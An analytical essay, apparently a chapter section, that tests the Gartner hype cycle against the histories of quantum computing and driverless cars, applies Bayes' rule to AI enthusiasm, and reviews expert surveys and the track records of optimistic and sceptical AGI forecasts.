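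Quantinuum's record error rate applies to storing information, not calculating with it. In a simple operation between two logical qubits, the company measured about seven errors per 100,000 uses, more than ten times the record rate. Steven Flammia, a quantum researcher at Virginia Tech who was not involved, said it was not yet clear whether error rates would stay low in more complex operations. Helios has 98 physical qubits, which is enough for only one of its best logical qubits at a time. No machine had yet combined IBM's number of logical qubits with Quantinuum's accuracy.

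Quantinuum (2026) announced that it aims to have a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029, and Costello, a cryptographer at Queensland University of Technology, reports the same target for IBM. One outside physicist estimates that known useful applications would need on the order of 100 logical qubits, so the first such machines might be useful to scientists well before they could break codes. The Department of Energy has already chosen eight scientific problems on which to judge them.

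## Hype cycles across technologies, and what the quantum comparison can show

Quantum computing's missed dates and later progress resemble the hype cycle, a pattern that many people in the technology industry take for granted. Expectations for a new technology climb too high, collapse, and then recover as people learn to use it. If most technologies followed this sequence, it would be a rough guide to what will happen to AI after the present boom.

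David Gerard, a cryptocurrency critic, traces the idea of the hype cycle to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before companies' computer departments find it useful. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, turned this observation into a curve with named stages, including a "peak of inflated expectations" and a "trough of disillusionment". The last stage, the "plateau of productivity", refers to steady, widespread use rather than a plateau in capability. Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve, and claims that an innovation often takes three to five years to complete the cycle, though "some fall off along the way".

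### Tests of the hype cycle

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's charts for the energy and utility industry from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and urged the company to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the evidence and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. The two papers appear to use the same 46 technologies, so they are closer to one test than two. They mainly criticise Gartner's method and don't settle how many technologies follow Gartner's curve.

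In 2016, the technology investor Michael Mullany found no useful review of Gartner's past hype cycle charts, so he wrote one. He went through all 17 yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the cycle. The opening of his review, republished as Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), describes the first chart, from 1995. Speech recognition looked almost ready on that chart but took decades longer to mature, and "emergent computing" has since disappeared from public view.

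The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of them fall into the trough, since the 20 in every 100 that recover are 40% of those that fall.

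| Path | Technologies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fell into the trough and recovered | 20 |
| Fell into the trough and did not recover | 30 |
| Never fell into the trough | 50 |

The last group includes some great successes. The Economist names cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a general collapse in enthusiasm. Railways and the internet, by contrast, went through the whole cycle. Investors lost fortunes, but the track and fibre-optic cable they paid for remained in use.

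These figures are rough, because they depend on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such "vibe-based data" could not support definite conclusions. Some of the failures may also be temporary. A similar count in 1975 would have put neural networks among the technologies that never recovered.

### Why the pattern seems more common than it is

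Mullany blames two biases, in a passage that Gerard quotes. Hindsight bias leads people to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. Survivor bias makes successful technologies easier to remember, because people still use them every day.

Survivor bias alone can make a minority of recoveries look like a large majority. Of the 50 technologies that fell into the trough, 20 (40%) recovered. If people remember 90% of those that recovered but only 10% of those that did not, they remember 18 recoveries and 3 failures, so recovery seems to follow disappointment 86% of the time.

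Gartner's charts add to the problem because some technologies vanish from later editions and others first appear when they are already succeeding. Gerard points out that the smartphone entered the charts in 2006 on the slope up from the trough, without having been at the peak.

AI has appeared on Gartner's charts under several names. Dice (2014) listed "natural-language question-answering" among the technologies climbing towards the peak. A Gartner research director told Fortune (2016) that machine learning was at peak hype. Generative AI, which includes language models, first appeared in 2020 and was on its way into the trough by August 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). All three labels cover work that now relies on deep learning, so the number of cycles deep learning has been through depends on how Gartner divides up the field.

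The 2024 placement was also a poor guide to what happened next. In the same month, The Economist reported that the shares of Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 10% from their July peak, and that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. This could have looked like the start of another AI winter, but by late 2026 the leading developers were earning many times as much. Gartner may still have been right that expectations were falling, because its curve measures expectations, and customers can spend more even as they become less excited.

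### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful second comparison because they went through a long delay and now carry paying passengers. DARPA's attempt at a self-driving military vehicle ended in 1987. Interest revived after several vehicles completed a DARPA desert race in 2005, and Google began its own project in 2009. Gartner's 2014 hype cycle chart showed autonomous vehicles climbing towards the peak, and company leaders were already promising dates for their arrival.

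| Made in | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people would have access within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | A ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors | A robotaxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless public rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 |
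| 2019 | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

These companies underestimated how much reliability a public service needs. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. It will complete 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without a dangerous mistake, and the passengers will probably be impressed. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. If even one in ten of the car's mistakes injured someone, the car would hurt people about 27 times as often as human drivers. Each kind of mistake is rare, so engineers can find the remaining ones only by driving or simulating enormous distances.

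Waymo's service has grown quickly since then. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, and puts the number of markets at 15. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, had counted 14 cities in September 2026. After the same expansion, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and noted that Waymo keeps its fleet size secret. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week.

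Data from California's regulator provide an independent check on the scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was a record, though it followed a slow summer. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and Waymo pays for those miles, so a technically successful service can still struggle to make money.

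The safety figures come from Waymo itself. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which may make Waymo's rate look better than it should. But Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction that empty cars cannot explain.

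Driverless cars still account for a tiny share of driving. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year, which is about one mile for every 16,000 of the roughly 3.3 trillion that Americans drive annually. In 2026, someone could truthfully say that driverless cars are a working product in more than a dozen cities or that they have barely begun to replace human drivers.

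The people who promised driverless cars by 2020 were wrong, but Waymo's success shows that the missed dates did not prove the technology would never work. Waymo succeeded partly by narrowing the task. Its engineers map each area in detail before opening the service there to the public, and staff at remote centres can advise the software in confusing situations. Developers of AGI cannot narrow the task in this way, because AGI has to be general. Waymo's success is therefore stronger evidence that engineers can eventually make one difficult skill reliable than that they can do the same for a general system.

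### What quantum computing and deep learning have in common

Quantum computing's rapid progress since 2024 has weakened the claim that companies in the field promised too much for decades. People who compare quantum computing with AI often use that claim to argue that AI will disappoint too, because AI companies now make similar promises. The two fields do share some problems.

Companies in both fields raise money based on what they expect to build, so their leaders have a reason to name early dates. Those dates therefore deserve less weight, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because executives have the same incentive whether or not their engineers can deliver on time.

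Both fields also produce demonstrations that outsiders mistake for products. A quantum computer can beat ordinary machines at a task with no practical use, and a language model can pass a professional examination without being able to do the job. Both results are genuine, but observers assume that a machine that can do one difficult thing can also do the ordinary work around it.

Reliability is the deepest similarity between quantum computing and AI. Small error rates ruin long quantum calculations, and LeCun applies the same arithmetic to long answers from language models. The arithmetic also applies to the miles a driverless car travels and the steps an AI agent takes. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time.

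Redundancy can reduce errors in both quantum computing and AI, but it works well only if the errors are largely independent. Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and a developer takes the majority answer from three runs. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers agree, the error rate falls to 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula applies to the simple three-qubit code. If the model misunderstands the question in the same way every time, the error rate stays at 10%. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Quantum engineers measure correlated errors and redesign their chips to suppress them, but AI developers find it harder to identify the mistakes their models share.

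### Where the comparison breaks down

Deep learning is widely used and paid for while it is still improving. For most of its history, quantum computing had no product that did useful work better than an ordinary computer, and investors had to fund nearly all of its progress in advance. AI companies can use revenue from today's models to develop the next ones, and their customers find faults that laboratory tests would have missed. Customers can also check some of the companies' claims. A programmer who uses a model every day soon learns whether a new version is better, but almost nobody outside a specialist laboratory can judge a claim about logical qubits.

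This difference is strong evidence that AI companies have more to sell than promises. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, since customers also paid for expert systems, which did not lead to AGI.

The second difference is that quantum theory specifies what a working machine needs, so researchers could estimate how many qubits it would take to break RSA-2048. There is no accepted theory of what AGI requires. Developers can measure how well a model performs on a test, but they cannot calculate how much more computing power, data or time would produce AGI, or whether any amount would.

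Either side can use this second difference. A sceptic might say that quantum engineers knew what they had to build and were still late, so AI developers, who do not know, should expect an even longer delay. A supporter of scaling might reply that a quantum computer must meet demanding requirements before it can break codes, but nobody has shown that AGI has a similarly demanding minimum, so it might need less than most people think.

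The sceptic has the better argument about missing ideas. The threshold theorem gave quantum engineers good reason to expect that a larger machine of the same basic design would work. AI researchers disagree about whether that is true of their systems, and deep learning has no comparable theorem, since scaling laws cover only the error in predicting text. The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that deep learning can produce it. Deep learning therefore gives less reason for confidence that only engineering remains than quantum computing did in 1996.

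The lack of a theory mainly adds uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. It makes a very long wait more plausible, because the method could fail for reasons nobody has identified, but it also makes an early arrival harder to rule out. A physicist in 2010 could have calculated that no quantum computer would break RSA-2048 within a year or two, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

Quantum computing is a better example of how long engineering can take after the conceptual breakthroughs have happened than of a field delayed by the lack of one. Physicists had the main principles, including the threshold theorem, by 1996, and later ideas such as the surface code improved a route that was already known. AI developers could face the same kind of delay even if no ideas are missing.

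Aaronson has drawn the comparison the other way, using AI's history as a warning for quantum computing. He says exaggerated claims could lead to a "quantum winter" like the winters in AI, and worries that disappointed investors and governments would withdraw support from good research along with bad. This comparison gives little support to the view that deep learning will fail, because neural networks survived a long period of neglect and later became the leading approach.

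### How much enthusiasm should change anyone's mind

Under Bayes' rule, how far evidence should change the probability of a claim depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that present methods are sufficient for AGI. Strong enthusiasm would be very likely if they were, say 90%. It would also be likely if they were not, say 80%, because investors and journalists get excited about many technologies that look promising. These numbers are invented. After seeing strong enthusiasm, the person should raise the probability to

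(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The same calculation, with more invented numbers, shows which observations would matter more.

| Observation | Chance if present methods suffice | Chance if they do not | New probability that they suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enthusiasm | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Customers spend heavily on AI | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| Little enthusiasm | 10% | 20% | 33% |
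| A model built with present methods learns a new job over a year as well as a person | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Ten times the computing power brings no improvement on unfamiliar problems | 10% | 50% | 17% |

The last two observations change the probability a great deal because each would surprise one side of the dispute. A model that learned a job over a year would have done something that sceptics say present methods cannot do. Many sceptics expect models to fail to improve on unfamiliar problems even with far more computing power, and supporters of scaling would find that failure hard to explain.

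More enthusiasm of the same kind would not add much. Raising the probability from 50% to 80% would take about 12 independent signs of enthusiasm, each as informative as the first. The signs are far from independent, because investors follow other investors and journalists report on what they do. A hundred enthusiastic articles based on the same announcement may contain little more information than one.

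A boom alone is also hardly a reason to lower the probability that a method is sufficient. Some sceptics argue that a boom is a warning because earlier booms ended badly. That would be right only if strong enthusiasm were more likely when a method is insufficient than when it is sufficient, but both good and bad ideas attract money.

Quantum computing's delays are even weaker evidence about whether deep learning is sufficient for AGI. They would have been about equally likely either way, since the difficulty of controlling qubits does not depend on what neural networks can learn. If someone starts with a 50% probability that deep learning is sufficient and puts the chance of those delays at 70% in both cases, the probability stays at 50%.

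These delays can justify adjusting a forecast of dates, because they show how people misjudge difficult engineering. Brin promised public access to driverless cars within five years, and it took eight, or 1.6 times as long. The quantum researchers who set goals for 2012 needed more than twice the time they had allowed. Applying the same ratios to Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years for AGI would give roughly three to seven years. That correction is probably too large for a typical forecast, because both examples are well-known misses and some targets are met on time, such as IBM's for its 1,121-qubit chip.

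## Expert surveys and the record of past AI forecasts

Famous misses make forecasters look worse than they are, because few people remember the ordinary forecasts that came true. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking many researchers the same question, including people whose opinions never reach the news. They show what researchers believe about the ideas AGI may still need, but how much weight those beliefs deserve depends on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

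### The AAAI survey on scaling

The most widely quoted survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which combined a study by 24 experienced researchers with a survey of its community. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) quotes the main result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

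Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers had rejected scaling up large language models. Fortune (2025) presented the survey result as support for LeCun's view that bigger language models will not reach human-level AI. But the survey asked about "current AI approaches", which is broader, and the 76% may not be a share of all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between those figures, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

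Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The survey therefore mostly reflects academic opinion. Academics have less to gain from promoting scaling than employees of AI companies do, but they also see less of the companies' unpublished work.

People who doubt that scaling is enough may disagree about how many ideas are missing. Answers to another question in the survey suggest that many respondents had a known idea in mind. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic, rule-based methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person. Symbolic methods are as old as the field, so these respondents may expect AGI to come from combining two existing approaches, though combining them could itself take a new idea. The study's chapter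 on robots was fairly hopeful, suggesting that researchers "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for human-level performance.

The society published the study in March 2025, only six months after OpenAI released its first model with reasoning training. A respondent who took "current AI approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs could have been right about those runs without foreseeing what reasoning training would add.

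### Surveys that ask about breakthroughs

Cybernews, a technology news site, asked a more direct question in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% of the 103 researchers who took part said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were. Even if the 103 had been a random sample of researchers, the margin of error on the first figure would be about ten percentage points.

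Cybernews also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By that fairly loose definition, 23 of the 103 respondents thought AGI already existed and 45 more expected it within five years. These 68 and the 54 who thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough add up to 122, so at least 19 respondents must have held both views. A sizeable minority therefore thinks that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or close, a combination that the usual argument from missing ideas does not account for.

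Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, just as deep learning was starting to succeed. It asked specialists which approaches would help most and let them choose several from a list. Nearly half chose cognitive science, about 40% chose neural networks and about a third chose methods that were then completely unknown. A majority did not choose neural networks, which have since produced most of the progress.

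None of these surveys included a question about how many breakthroughs AGI needs. Such a question would have to define how important an idea must be to count as a breakthrough, for example by asking how many ideas as important as the transformer are missing. Otherwise two researchers with the same expectations could answer "two" and "twenty".

### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of large surveys on when machines will match people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that it asked nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who responded. The group collected answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote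 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

The survey's respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents answered a second question about when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

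| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors cannot fully explain the gap. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that are hard to automate, while "every task" makes them think about AI in general. Since the answer depends so much on the wording, neither date should be read as a precise forecast.

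The steady shift towards earlier dates is better evidence, since the wording of the question stayed nearly the same. In 2016 respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and in 2024 they put it 18 years away. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that most researchers had not expected language models to improve so quickly.

This trend is not a good reason to expect forecasts to keep moving earlier, because anyone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should move it now. The date moved 19 years earlier over eight years, and if it continued at that rate, the forecast date would be the current year in about 2030. Forecasts also move in both directions. Among the individual forecasters that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows, nearly all those who changed their dates during 2025 moved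 them later, and everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

Comparing different groups can also exaggerate the change. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The earlier figure is close to the AI Impacts results of 2016 and 2022, but the later one matches the scorecard's figure for Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. In the AI Impacts series, researchers' forecasts had moved only to 2042.

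O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such forecasts, because this treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how much they disagree. In their mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, hype was the main worry about AI for only about 5%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events. Panellists spend much longer on their answers than people usually spend on a survey. In the first three rounds, experts took a median of 44 minutes per survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

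The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would judge such a system to exist before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

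If AGI arrives this century, the experts think there is a 25% chance that it will exist by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it will not arrive this century, these fall to about 20%, 40% and 60%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050, the year people often quote. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

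The question also asks about panellists' future opinions. This adds a delay, since AGI could exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it did. Similar wording led to a reporting error in an earlier round, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would fall on the border between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to split evenly, without giving rapid progress a 50% chance. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

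### How the optimists have done

The first generation of AI researchers made several forecasts with dates. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published theirs in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Marvin Minsky published one in his textbook *Computation* (1967), and *Life* magazine quoted another from an interview, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

| Made in | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
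|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | It took 39 years |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines could replace people in every job in much less than 25 years | Wrong |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | Wrong |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong |

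Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by a factor of about four, even though it was about one well-defined game. The other three forecasts were about something close to AGI and failed completely. All four came from founders of the field, who had good reasons to promote it, so they may not be typical of forecasts by AI researchers in general.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. Ten years later, he raised the estimate to 100 trillion and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. His hardware forecasts were good. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for about $5 million that roughly reached the first figure, and consumer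 graphics chips came close to the higher one in the early 2020s.

No machine in 2003 was anywhere near as intelligent as a person, so Moravec's hardware estimate was not enough to predict when human-level AI would arrive. One possible explanation is that ideas were missing. Another is that machines had too little computing power to learn, since learning takes far more computing than using what has been learned. At 10 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²¹ operations in its first 20 years. A machine of that speed would need 20 years to learn as much, even with a method as efficient as the brain's. OpenAI used about 50 times as many operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. Both explanations could be right, and Moravec's record is not enough to distinguish them.

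Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. That range is suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to check soon. Most of the dates fell outside it, however, so the joke that AI is always 20 years away is only partly true.

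Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a finding many writers have repeated. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the spreadsheet column they had used to identify experts recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, those working specifically on AGI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so this difference need not reflect better information.

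Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts he plotted came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

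Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group that later lost its funding, polled 67 researchers in 1972. Their median estimate was that machines would reach adult human intelligence in about 50 years, or around 2022. That was probably also too early, but it was far more cautious than the statement *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970. The record is therefore much stronger evidence of overconfidence among some of the field's leaders than among its ordinary members.

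Recent optimistic statements can be hard to score. In an October 2024 essay later quoted by Fortune, Amodei wrote that powerful AI, his preferred term for something like AGI, "could come as early as 2026". If it doesn't arrive by then, he won't have been proved wrong, because he said only that it could. Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026, which the Effective Altruism Forum's scorecard lists as the most aggressive public claim, is easier to score. But the result still depends on how AGI is defined, since 23 of the researchers in the Cybernews survey would already count the forecast as correct.

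### How the sceptics have done

Claims that deep learning has reached its limits also have a record of failure. Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, wrote *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way* in May 2018, a month before OpenAI published GPT-1. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Both were wrong if a wall means a plateau in measured capability. But Marcus largely argued that networks were unreliable and that scaling would not fix this, and he has done better on that narrower point. In December 2022, before GPT-4's release, he correctly predicted that it would still invent facts and make foolish errors.

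LeCun made an unusually specific prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a language model, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this because it was too obvious. Within about a year, models could correctly say what happens to the object. The example no longer supports LeCun's view, though he can still argue that models lack a proper understanding of the physical world.

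In November 2024 Marcus said that language models had reached diminishing returns. This time Sutskever partly agreed, telling Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. But developers had already begun to use reasoning training, and models kept improving, which shows that progress can continue even when one way of improving models is running out.

The sceptic Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor, published a list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. To hold himself accountable, he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since, and he plans to continue until 2050. Most of the predictions give the earliest year in which he thinks something could happen, marked "NET" for "no earlier than".

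Brooks's caution about cars has held up well. He expected driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, while many companies had been promising them by about 2020. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026. He also predicted that a generally recognised next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, probably from work already published. Language models and the transformer fit his dates, and he counts them as a success. But language models are deep learning, so a stricter judge would mark the prediction wrong or undecided.

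One of his less successful predictions was about programs that could converse while keeping track of long-term context and avoiding obvious repeated patterns. He expected them in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in public use no earlier than 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 arguably arrived sooner, depending on what counts as long-term context, but his error was small compared with those of the optimists. His format also helps him, since a "no earlier than" forecast with a distant enough date is almost certain to succeed. His judgement is tested only by the predictions where he named a fairly early date or also set a latest one.

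Senior AI researchers correctly predicted in 2016 that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. That March, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI ask 193 of its Fellows when they expected it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years. Most chose more than 25 years, and a quarter chose never, but those forecasts can't be checked yet.

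### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts about test scores are easier to judge because they can be checked soon and leave less room for argument. Experts have mostly been too cautious in these forecasts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

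The example is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. Before the jump, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, luck on a few of them can change the score by as much as years of expected progress would.

Other results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress, though. The Institute found that experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI won gold in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a programming task AI would be able to complete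 with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new measurement was already within half an hour of the median expert's forecast.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, found a more mixed pattern when he paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict four AI benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress on contest mathematics and general knowledge, where scale and better data helped. In mathematics, they expected a score of 13%, but the best model reached 50%. They slightly overestimated progress on a reliability problem, getting image classifiers to resist pictures altered to fool them.

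Survey medians for AGI may therefore be too late, but this record doesn't justify moving them by any fixed amount. An expert who underestimates how soon a model will pass a mathematics test may also underestimate how soon it will do other tasks that resemble such tests. The record contains much less evidence about learning a job over a year or judging which research question is worth asking, so a panellist who was wrong about every score could still be right about when AI will do those things.

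### Does a record of being right settle the present dispute?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), warn against trusting deep-learning researchers merely because they have proved sceptics wrong before. Those researchers kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and they succeeded. But the confidence that helped them persist could also lead them to overestimate how far the same method will go.

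Geoffrey Hinton is an example of a researcher whose ideas were thoroughly vindicated but who still made a poor forecast. In 2016, four years after his group's network won the image-recognition contest that convinced the field that deep learning worked, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, and he has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing. He was right that networks could learn to read images, but a radiologist's job involves much more than that.

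A perfect forecasting record can be weak evidence of judgement. Suppose deep learning has overcome ten obstacles in a row. An enthusiast who always predicts success would have been right every time. An expert who considers each obstacle separately and is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of matching that record (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten correct predictions of success are therefore more typical of the enthusiast than of the expert. Yet if the eleventh obstacle does need a new idea, the expert will probably notice what the enthusiast is certain to miss.

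The successes are still evidence about deep learning, because a method that has overcome ten obstacles has proved unusually general. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out only the further claim that these successes prove the foresight of deep learning's supporters.

Sceptics who cite past AI winters have to pass the same test. Someone who predicts disappointment during every boom would have been right about expert systems in the 1980s and wrong about deep learning in 2018. The critics of expert systems who deserve credit are those who explained what was wrong, as Chandrasekaran did in 1984 when he said that more rules and faster computers would not make up for weak theories of knowledge. Language models acquire their knowledge in a different way, so a sceptic who applies his explanation to them has to show that they have a similar weakness.

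The two sides also make claims that fail at different rates. A forecast of "AGI by 1985" is proved wrong when the date passes, so the list of failed optimistic forecasts keeps growing. The claim that deep learning alone will never produce AGI can be disproved only by building AGI that way. Sceptics risk being proved wrong only when they name something specific, such as LeCun's object on the table, and optimists can avoid that risk by saying "could". A count of each side's failures therefore partly measures how willing people were to be precise, and those who make specific claims deserve some credit even when they are wrong.

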